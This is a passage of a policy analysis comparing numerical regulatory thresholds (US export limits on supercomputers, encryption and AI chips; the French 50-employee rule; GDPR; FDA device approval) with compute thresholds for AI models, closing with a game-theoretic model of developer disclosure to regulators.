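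## What happened when supercomputers, encryption and AI chips were regulated by numerical limits

The European Commission's difficulty in keeping its threshold up to date is an old problem in American export law. Since the 1990s, the US government has set numerical limits on supercomputers, encryption software and AI chips, and required a licence to send anything above those limits to certain countries. The disputes over supercomputers and encryption lasted long enough to show how companies respond when a limit falls behind the technology.

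### Supercomputers

For most of the 1990s, an American company needed a licence to sell a fast computer to China or Russia, because laboratories there could use it to design weapons. The Commerce Department rated computers by their calculated top speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), whereas training compute is a total number of operations.

In February 1994, a Commerce Department rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), raised the supercomputer limit from 195 MTOPS. By January 2002, the limit for sales to countries such as China was 190,000 MTOPS, having doubled about every ten months on average. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for Congress, counted seven revisions since 1993.

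From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell to Western Europe and Japan without a licence, but could sell almost nothing to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Most arguments were about the third tier, about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table shows the fastest computer that a civilian buyer in those countries could get without a licence.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in the third tier (MTOPS) |
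|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Until August 2000, the limit was lower for military buyers, so exporters also had to find out who the customer really was. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) noted that this could be hard in China, and that the government sometimes had information about a buyer that the seller lacked. The 1996 changes cut computer export licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, but also moved much of the screening from officials to companies. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and in July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

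Congress had already tightened the rules in late 1997 by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Agencies then had ten days to object. The requirement soon applied to ordinary office machines. Shiver reported in *Computer Firms Push for Relaxing Export Curbs* (1999) that by March 1999 a single Intel Pentium III chip could perform nearly 1,200 MTOPS, so a computer with two of them exceeded the limit.

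Apple used the limit to advertise its Power Mac G4, which came out in 1999, after President Bill Clinton had announced a higher limit but before all of the increase took effect. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the company boasted that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, and called rival machines with Pentium chips "harmless."

### How the industry got the limit raised

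Intel, IBM, Dell and Apple belonged to a lobbying group called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. In March 1999, it told a Senate committee that foreign companies would sell nearly 800,000 computers above the 2,000 MTOPS limit that year. After months of industry lobbying, senior Republicans wrote to Clinton asking for a change, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. Many Republicans had accused Clinton of being too lenient towards China, so the industry had won over some of his critics.

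The evidence that export controls harmed the industry was weaker than its lobbyists suggested. GAO's *Export Controls*, a companion audit from September 1998, found that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in third-tier countries. Most of their competition overseas came from subsidiaries of American companies, which had to follow the same rules. The companies had a better case about the future, because licensing every office computer would be impractical.

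Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, wanted to tie the limit to what manufacturers sold in large numbers, so that officials would not have to make a new judgement each time. The Defense Department rejected this automatic indexing. The White House planned to review the limits every six months instead, which gave companies a regular occasion to lobby.

Officials also relied on companies for the facts. In August 2001, the coalition wrote to the Commerce Department to ask for a higher limit. The president's report to Congress that December predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips and a total performance approaching 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the report listed as manufacturers and found that only Unisys was making one, and that some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not formally studied foreign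 availability and told GAO that they lacked the resources to do so.

Existing controls barely restricted trade at that level. Companies applied for 16 licences in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved all but one. The increase also annoyed allies, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated such controls, had not agreed to it. Its other members kept their limit at 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies could sell some computers without a licence when their foreign competitors still needed one.

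### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

A more basic problem with limiting individual machines was that engineers could link many cheap computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS built from readily available parts, when the limit for China was 28,000, and called the control system "ineffective." GAO was more cautious in its next audit because clusters were harder to run than to build. Without software from a manufacturer, operators had to do much of the scheduling and data handling by hand. Raising the limit could therefore give a weapons laboratory a convenient machine that it had struggled to assemble.

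The auditors also repeatedly found that presidents had not done the security analysis that Congress required. The August 2000 report discussed 22 military uses of computers, while an earlier government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on machines at or below the new limit. It may have been impossible to list every use, but the government kept choosing new limits based on what companies were about to sell, and only afterwards explained why the sales were safe.

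By then, neither officials nor the industry thought MTOPS was a good measure. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and took little account of how quickly data moved through the machine. It also counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap chips did quickly for video and sound but which mattered less for scientific work. Counting them could overstate a computer's scientific ability by a factor of two, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

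The new formula, adjusted peak performance, counted only floating-point operations on high-precision numbers. It multiplied a machine's top speed by 0.9 if it used vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it didn't. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. A vector supercomputer reached it at about 0.83 trillion actual operations a second, while a machine built from ordinary processors reached it only at 2.5 trillion. This let officials concentrate on specialised military-grade machines instead of most commercial ones.

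The new measure was better, but choosing the limit was still a problem. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not determine why officials had picked 0.75 over the alternatives. Commerce had licensed 29 computers with extensive conditions since 2002, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence under the new limit.

Companies mostly complied with the limit while lobbying to raise it. Its clarity spared them arguments over how fast each machine was, but also made it easy for the industry to attack, because anyone could compare 2,000 MTOPS with the speed of a computer on sale in a shop. The dispute probably lasted longer because the limit needed constant revision and every revision was a political decision. Repealing the 1997 law would have removed some of that conflict, but the House of Representatives rejected repeal by 217 votes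 to 207 in May 2003 (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). A year later, new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the limit in the 1997 law.

### Encryption

The dispute over encryption took place at the same time as the one over computers and involved some of the same companies. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, the US government classed most encryption software as a munition. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, and strong encryption in ordinary products would make that harder.

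In 1992, the US government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software that used certain encryption methods with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key.

Companies redesigned their products to fit the limits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered a version with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. Offering both was costly, and the foreign version was obviously worse. In August 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days using computers at several research institutions. This gave foreign customers good reason to distrust American software that met the export rules.

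Meanwhile, in April 1993, the Clinton administration had proposed another solution, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys. Two government agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock a chip, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. Manufacturers did not have to use the chip, but the administration hoped that government purchases and easier export approval would make it a standard.

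Technology companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone with a Clipper chip, because the American government could listen to its calls. Civil-liberties groups objected to giving the government the means to decrypt private conversations. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

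The Clinton administration still wanted the authorities to be able to recover encryption keys. From the end of 1996, it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a system for key recovery. Companies could meet a 40-bit limit by changing their software, but this condition required them to help with a policy that many of them and their customers opposed. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to break a 56-bit key in under three days. That autumn, the administration dropped the recovery condition for 56-bit products.

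The most important lawsuit was brought by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him that he needed an export licence, and in 1995 he sued with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A federal judge ruled that computer source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999, a divided appeals court agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional as applied to his source code, largely because they gave officials too much discretion and had too few procedural safeguards. The court later withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government changed its rules before the panel did so. The case ended in 2003 without a final appellate ruling.

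The administration announced the main change in September 1999 and put it into effect in January 2000. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. The government in effect replaced a numerical limit with a review, because no key length would both protect customers and let intelligence agencies read their messages.

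The 40-bit limit gave companies a quick way to get ordinary products approved, so it may have delayed the worst of the fight. It also gave researchers a target they could break in public. The sharpest conflict was over the demand for spare keys and the discretion of licensing officials, and a limit on key length could not settle either issue.

### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department wrote a training-compute limit into export law. The AI diffusion rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of certain models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Openly published weights were exempt. Under the rule, a developer would have needed permission to move its own model to a data centre in many countries, whereas California later used the same figure to trigger disclosure.

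The model limit was a small part of a rule that set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Chip makers, cloud companies and allied governments protested, mainly about the chip restrictions. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies were then unsure whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance still applied.

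The rule formally remained in the regulations for another 18 months, so the 10^26 limit was still there when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. The department removed the control on model weights that November (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Nobody enforced the limit, so we can't tell whether developers would have kept models just below it or applied for licences. The episode suggests that a clear limit on models won't do much to calm relations between companies and governments if it is part of a rule that companies oppose for other reasons.

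### Renting computing power to Chinese companies

The rule that replaced it took effect on November 19, 2026. Existing controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on those chips in other countries. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or their subsidiaries.

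"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives the same figure.

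This is a low limit for training a leading model. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 760 H100s would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. ChinaTalk points out that the limit is low enough to cover large deployments that only run models as well as those that train them.

The drafters avoided one weakness of the old supercomputer rules by counting the combined capacity of linked data centres. If an operator gives a Chinese customer 7 million units at each of two sites that work as one system, the total is 14 million and the operator needs a licence. Two entirely separate sites with 10 million each would both stay below the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, so some operators may well redesign their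 data centres.

Licence decisions are harder to predict than the capacity limit because officials will decide case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, the rule lists no factors for them to consider. The Commerce Department expects about a hundred more applications a year. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres that already provide this service must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

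Commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which video to show next, need no licence. This exception could matter a great deal, because DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. DayOne runs the two largest of the data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor that ChinaTalk links to Chinese tenants. The same chips can recommend videos or train a language model, so an inspector has to find out what the customer is doing with them. Exporters had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they had to tell a civilian laboratory from a military one.

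### First reactions to the rental rule

Some companies had already begun limiting business with Chinese customers. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to China's Tencent in early November after US officials raised concerns. That month, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from companies outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A large data centre could meet Nvidia's condition by doing 70 percent of its business with non-Chinese customers and still exceed the government's limit by renting far more than 760 H100s' worth of computing power to a Chinese one.

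Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Hindustan Times that compliance costs should be modest, because data centres ought to know their customers already. He welcomed the rule but expected its success to depend on enforcement. Chip makers face more immediate disruption from a separate part of the rule, which makes it harder to manufacture advanced chips for some foreign designers. TSMC and Samsung have paused some shipments to Chinese companies, and Holland & Knight expects problems for designers in Israel.

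Lawyers have mostly questioned the government's authority. The Commerce Department previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also backed a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The department now says renting advanced chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects this retroactive reading to surprise many companies that thought they were obeying the law.

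That claim seems more likely to cause a lawsuit than the figure of 12 million, because a company can measure and reduce its capacity but can't change a contract that it fulfilled in 2024. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send comments, and Morrison Foerster suggests using them to challenge both the limit and the method of adding up linked sites. Companies again have a precise public number to lobby about, but without licensing criteria they don't know what happens above it.

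The government is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, although the bureau will enforce it. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it vigorously. It estimates that blocking each additional 10% of China's rented computing power would delay the growth of the country's frontier computing capacity by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The estimate comes from a model and doesn't measure how capable Chinese AI will be.

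### Blocked sales and required disclosures

Companies have a stronger reason to fight export limits than most compute-threshold laws. If a computer maker couldn't get a licence for a $5 million machine in 1999, it lost the sale and perhaps the customer. California's disclosure law doesn't stop a developer from selling its model. Developers will therefore probably resist such a law less than the old export disputes suggest.

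An American export limit restrains American sellers, so a foreign competitor, such as a Japanese company, may take the business. The EU AI Act, by contrast, applies to anyone who puts a covered model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A company can complain that the rules raise its costs, but not that its foreign rivals can sell in Europe without following them.

The supercomputer rules also covered far more products. By 1999, they were at risk of requiring notice for office computers that companies sold by the hundred thousand, whereas the median forecast puts about two dozen AI models above the 10^26 threshold at the end of 2026. Compute thresholds also cover more models over time, but a regulator can read 24 reports more easily than it can track 800,000 computers. The lower EU threshold covers more models, and their number is growing faster, so it is closer to where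 the supercomputer rules stood before they reached ordinary office computers.

Encryption had millions of potential users who wanted privacy from the government. Their interest in privacy brought companies allies among civil-liberties groups and gave Bernstein a constitutional argument. Requiring AI developers to send a regulator incident reports doesn't threaten users in the same way, though requiring them to hand over users' private conversations with a model would come much closer.

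These differences would shrink if a threshold law gave officials the power to stop a release. Under the system Amodei proposed in November, a developer could lose months of sales while an agency decided whether its model was safe. The developer would then have much the same reason as Intel had in 1999 to fight over the agency's limits and criteria.

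## What studies of data-protection, firm-size and product-approval rules found

The export disputes left a long record of lobbying but few good measurements of what the limits cost. Economists have better figures for France, where a company that reaches 50 employees must, among other things, set up a works council to represent its staff, create a health and safety committee and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about its workforce. As with a compute threshold, these duties depend on one number, and a company can choose to stay below it.

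### French companies with 49 employees

Small companies outnumber large ones, and the count normally falls smoothly as size rises. Suppose the number of companies with n employees is proportional to 1/n². If 1,000 companies have 40 employees, about 666 should have 49 and 640 should have 50. If a rule applies from 50 employees and the actual counts are 900 and 350, there are 234 more companies than expected just below the threshold and 290 fewer at it. Economists call this excess bunching. A company has reason to stay at 49 if the profit it gives up by not growing is less than the cost of complying. A costly rule therefore holds back companies that would otherwise have grown well past 50, and economists use the size of the excess to help estimate that cost.

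Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, applied this method to French companies from 1995 to 2007. They found a bulge in the number of companies just below 50 employees and a gap just above, while American companies showed no such bulge. They mainly compare the real distribution with the smooth one that their model predicts without the rule. They estimate that the duties cost large companies the same as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would, and cost France 3.4 percent of GDP. They estimate that the GDP loss would be 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely, because fewer people would become unemployed. Small companies gain from the rule, since they pay lower wages and have none of the duties.

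Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, tested whether the limit also discourages companies from inventing. They matched patents to the tax records of 182,347 French companies that started with 10 to 100 employees, covering 1994 to 2007. Larger companies are generally more likely to have a patent, but the share of companies with one drops abruptly just below 50 employees. Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the economists also looked at what happened when foreign demand grew for the products of 20,640 exporting manufacturers. Most responded by patenting more, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less.

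Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties reduce French innovation by 5.7 percent, but this number is uncertain. The middle half of their simulated results runs from about 1 to 10 percent, and different assumptions about the return on research spending give estimates from 2.9 to 9.2 percent. The losses were all in minor improvements. Companies apparently still pursued major inventions, perhaps because a major invention would make them grow so far past 50 employees that the extra cost hardly mattered.

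Both studies use the number of employees that companies declared on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) counted employees from payroll records instead in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, and the spike at 49 disappeared. At the limit, the share of companies that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 to 70 percent. Companies with 50 employees became much more likely to leave out exactly one, those with 51 to leave out two, and so on.

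Companies risked little by misreporting their headcount on the tax form, and the reported figure was often the only one that employees and unions could look up. The share of companies with a works council rose from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared headcount passed 49. Many companies therefore seem to have avoided the duties without staying small. Garicano and colleagues report that their results hold up when they allow for evasion, but the payroll records cast doubt on whether so many companies really stopped hiring at 49. The studies are better evidence that companies disliked the duties than of how much growth France lost.

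### Apps, investors and websites under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies of all sizes that handle the personal data of people in the EU. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Researchers can easily compare behaviour before and after this single start date, but they have much more trouble finding a group of companies that the law didn't affect, because many businesses outside Europe changed their practices too.

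In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR enforcement began, and the number of new ones fell by 47.2 percent. Apps that asked for sensitive information were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that didn't (29.7 percent against 15.6 percent). However, developers in the EU and in six distant countries had similar rates of exit. The economists concluded that the law had affected the whole world and that they had no proper control group.

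Something other than the GDPR could have produced the same pattern of exits. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and that more than 116,000 vanished in a single day, over a month before enforcement began. The total number of apps in Apple's store didn't fall nearly as sharply. This seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR caused the exits. The fall in new apps is stronger evidence of the GDPR's effect, because Janßen and colleagues also found it in Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it.

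Investors also made fewer deals in the EU, relative to the United States, once enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared investment in young European and American technology companies, using two databases of start-up funding from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the relative fall in monthly EU deals was 26.1 percent. It was about 31 percent for companies that relied more on data.

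The United States is a better comparison group than the app study had, but it is still imperfect. If an investor moved $10 million from Berlin to Boston, the European total would fall and the American one would rise, so the gap between them would grow by $20 million. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so such moves are less likely to explain the whole effect. The study also covers less than a year of enforcement, and the effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

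A follow-up, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after enforcement began. They also relied more on joint investments, particularly those led by a European investor. A local partner presumably had a better idea of what regulators expected.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites, using software that made them appear to be in France. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17 percent, mainly to the benefit of Google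 and Facebook.

Most of the drop happened within two days of the deadline, which makes the GDPR a very likely cause. By the end of the year, overall supplier use and concentration were back to their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The recovery is harder to interpret because the industry had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law. Regulators also didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have decided it was safe to go back to their old suppliers.

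### Medical devices

These three groups of companies could keep operating while they worked out how to comply, but a maker of high-risk medical devices in the United States has to wait for approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as an AI developer would under a licensing system. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) compared the first device of each new kind with later ones. The data cover 847 approvals between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

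The first device spent about 7.2 months, or 34 percent, longer in the approval process than the next one. Stern roughly estimates that such a delay costs more than 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. OrthoStreams reports that the delay came mostly from unfamiliarity with the procedure, not from new technology. A first device may still raise safety questions that the second doesn't, so not all of the 7.2 months was necessarily wasted.

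Delays like this favour companies that have the money to wait. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that smaller companies were less likely to go first, and that Stern thinks timely guidance documents would reduce the uncertainty.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines what happened when the FDA moved established medical devices into a less strictly regulated category. Makers of the highest-risk devices must run clinical trials, and approval costs them an average of $75 million. Makers of devices in the middle category mainly have to show a device is similar to one already on sale, which costs an average of $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of the lowest-risk devices only have to register.

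Rogers compared the reclassified devices with several control groups, including similar devices that the FDA had left alone. After devices moved from the highest category to the middle one, patent applications rose by 200 percent relative to the controls, and ten times as many new companies entered the market. Serious injuries and deaths from defective devices didn't rise significantly after that change, and they fell after devices moved from the middle category to the lowest. One likely reason for the fall is that manufacturers lost the protection from lawsuits that came with FDA clearance, so they had to take more care over safety.

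These results are strong evidence that expensive approval keeps companies out of a market, but they don't justify lighter rules for every new technology. The FDA reclassified devices only after years of use had shown how risky they were, and an AI model has no similar safety record before its release.

### When rules help companies enter a market

Rogers's results also offer some support for clear rules. A company entering the middle category can show that its product is similar to an approved one, whereas a company in the highest category has to prove its case from scratch. Entering the middle category also costs less, so it's impossible to tell how many of the new companies came because the procedure was clearer. But a known procedure probably helped companies with little experience of the FDA, which were among those whose innovation increased most.

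Rules can also make people more willing to trust a company. Aghion and colleagues cite research that found that US state laws protecting workers from dismissal increased innovation. An employee who has spent years on an invention has less to fear if the employer can't threaten to fire them to get more of the reward. But the evidence is mixed, because another study of the same laws found that they reduced productivity and employment.

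The GDPR also created business for suppliers that help with privacy compliance, as websites more than doubled their use of them. AI auditors could benefit from the Illinois law in the same way. Supporters of product approval argue that it gives customers confidence in unfamiliar products. Under the GDPR, though, websites kept the suppliers they already considered safe, which tended to be the biggest. An AI start-up below every threshold could similarly struggle to win business customers if they prefer a developer that has published a safety framework.

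### Which AI developers would gain by staying below a threshold

The French calculation works for AI as well. A developer that plans a training run slightly above a threshold can shrink it and avoid the duties, but it ends up with a weaker model. Suppose that every doubling of training compute is worth the same amount to the developer, and that it plans its run to make the most profit. The net loss from shrinking the run is then:

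loss = p × [C × ln(C/L) − (C − L)]

C is the size of the planned run and L is the limit, both in units of 10^26 operations. The price p is $140 million, the earlier estimate of the cost of renting chips for 10^26 operations, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first part of the formula is the value of the lost computation, and the second is the saving on chips.

A developer that cuts a training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 loses about $30.6 million in value but saves $28 million on chips. The net loss is $2.6 million, so the cut is worthwhile only if complying with the duties would cost more than that. Cutting a run of 10^27 operations to the same level would cost the developer almost $2 billion.

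The table shows the largest planned run worth shrinking at each of three possible compliance costs. The $2 million figure is the example audit fee from the debate over regulatory capture. The other two are Rogers's average costs of device approval. They are deliberately high, since no compute-threshold law in force requires anything like a clinical trial.

| Cost of complying | Share of the chip cost of a 10^26 run | Largest run worth shrinking to avoid a 10^26 limit | Largest run worth shrinking to avoid a 10^25 limit |
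|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1.4% | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| $24 million | 17% | 1.6 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| $75 million | 54% | 2.2 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^25 |

The leading developers, whose training runs use around 10^27 operations, have no reason to shrink them even at the highest compliance cost. Start-ups with little revenue also have little reason to, because their duties under the state laws are light. The companies that might have a reason are those with more than $500 million in revenue whose largest model would only just exceed 10^26 operations. If such a company already has a model above that threshold, keeping the next one below it saves less, because many of its duties will continue anyway.

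Developers have more reason to avoid crossing the compute threshold in Europe. The EU sets it at 10^25 operations rather than 10^26, so the same compliance cost is ten times larger relative to the cost of a training run at the threshold. The EU's duties also apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. If developers start keeping training runs just below a threshold, the pattern will probably be easier to detect at 10^25 than at 10^26.

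The real numbers could differ a good deal from this example. A developer in close competition might lose far more than the formula gives by releasing a slightly weaker model, while another might find a more efficient training method and lose nothing.

### How to look for bunching among AI models

Economists studying France can sort thousands of companies by exact number of employees, but there are far fewer AI models to study. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 implies about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about five would fall between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26. Finding ten or more in that range would be suspicious, but it would happen by chance about one time in thirty.

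Errors in outsiders' estimates of training compute could also hide a real cluster of models just below a threshold. A model that Epoch AI puts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could easily have taken 5 × 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^26, given the group's average error. A model known to fall a little short of a threshold, such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, is very weak evidence of the law's effect, because a company can end up there for many unrelated reasons.

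A better test would use developers' records of planned and completed training runs. If a company repeatedly cut planned runs from 1.1 × 10^26 to 9.8 × 10^25 operations after a law passed, and its budget and chip supply hadn't changed, the obvious explanation would be that it was avoiding the threshold. Officials in California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to see such records, because their laws require reports only from developers that cross the threshold or intend to.

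The French payroll records suggest that developers might also avoid a threshold by under-reporting their compute. A developer might train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations, decide that some of the reinforcement learning doesn't count, and declare 9.8 × 10^25. It would escape the duties that apply above 10^26 without making the model any weaker. Since few outsiders can check the figure, this would probably be easier than shrinking the run. Regulators could make under-reporting harder by publishing an exact counting method and occasionally comparing a developer's declaration with its cloud bills.

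### The cost of a rule and the cost of not understanding it

Most of these studies measure everything that happened after a rule took effect, so they can't fully separate the effect of compliance costs from the effect of fear of complying incorrectly. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, 85 percent complained of administrative burdens, 48 percent complained of additional costs, and 36 percent said they didn't know enough about the details. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because of the "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation."

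The timing of the GDPR's effects fits either explanation. Investors reacted much less to its adoption in 2016 than to the start of enforcement in 2018. They might have been waiting to see how strict regulators would be, but 2018 was also when companies had to start paying for compliance. The websites that dropped suppliers in May 2018 and later took them back might have learned what the law required, or noticed that nobody was enforcing it. Stern's study separates the two explanations better, because the first device and the next one faced the same kind of approval, and the later company's main advantage was that somebody had already been through the procedure.

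Uncertainty costs an AI developer more when the possible fine is larger. Suppose a company with €10 billion in worldwide revenue spends €5 million complying with the EU AI Act. The maximum fine, 3 percent of that revenue, would be €300 million. If the company sees a 5 percent chance that the Commission will reject its evaluations and impose the full fine, the expected cost is €15 million, three times what it spends on compliance. Guidance that reduced the chance to 1 percent would cut the expected cost by €12 million without weakening any of the company's duties.

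The threat is even greater for a developer that does little business in Europe. If the same company earned only €300 million a year there, one maximum fine would take a full year of its European sales. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with a large share, and they suspect this was because the GDPR bases fines on worldwide revenue. An AI developer in that position might delay or skip a European release.

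The state laws carry much less of this risk. A 5 percent chance of New York's maximum fine for a first violation has an expected cost of only $50,000, so a large developer has little financial reason to worry about an ambiguous clause. Uncertainty is a bigger problem with the Commission, which gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026. The first developers it investigates will be in much the same position as the makers of the first devices in Stern's study. If the Commission publishes clear reasons for its early decisions, later developers will know better what it expects.

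## Whether legal duties have made developers share more with governments

How openly developers answer the Commission's questions will depend partly on what they expect it to do with the answers. A company that fully describes a problem lets officials help, but also gives them evidence they could use to fine it. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) worked out when a purely self-interested company would take that risk.

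### Regulation as a repeated game

Scholz studied two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a manufacturer and the local agency agreed on a production change that cut emissions further, and at lower cost, than the legally required scrubber would have. In another, the two sides fought in court for years, until the company installed the smallest legal scrubber and ran it badly. Both sides did worse in the second case, but neither was being foolish, because either side can exploit the other's cooperation. A company can quietly do less than it promised a lenient inspector, and an inspector can let a helpful company pay for its own improvements and then demand the scrubber as well.

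An AI developer that finds dangerous flaws in its models is in a similar position. The table uses Scholz's illustrative yearly costs for the company. It keeps his proportions for the agency but counts flaws fixed instead of tons of pollution.

| | Agency helps to fix flaws | Agency punishes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer discloses everything** | Costs developer $2 million; 4 flaws fixed | Costs developer $4 million; 5 flaws fixed |
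| **Developer hides what it can** | Costs developer $1 million; 2 flaws fixed | Costs developer $3 million; 3 flaws fixed |

If the developer and the agency meet only once, the developer spends less by hiding flaws and the agency gets more flaws fixed by punishing, whatever the other does. They end up with three flaws fixed at a cost of $3 million, although both would prefer four fixed at $2 million.

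When the agency and a developer expect to meet every year, the agency can play tit for tat. It starts by helping, punishes the developer the year after the developer hides something, and resumes helping once the developer discloses again. Let w be today's value of a dollar due next year, allowing for the chance that they won't meet again. A developer that always discloses pays 2/(1 − w) million dollars in total, while one that always hides pays 1 + 3w/(1 − w) million. Scholz uses w = 0.8 for a typical industrial company. Disclosure then costs $10 million and hiding $13 million, so a selfish company discloses. It would hide if w were below 0.5.

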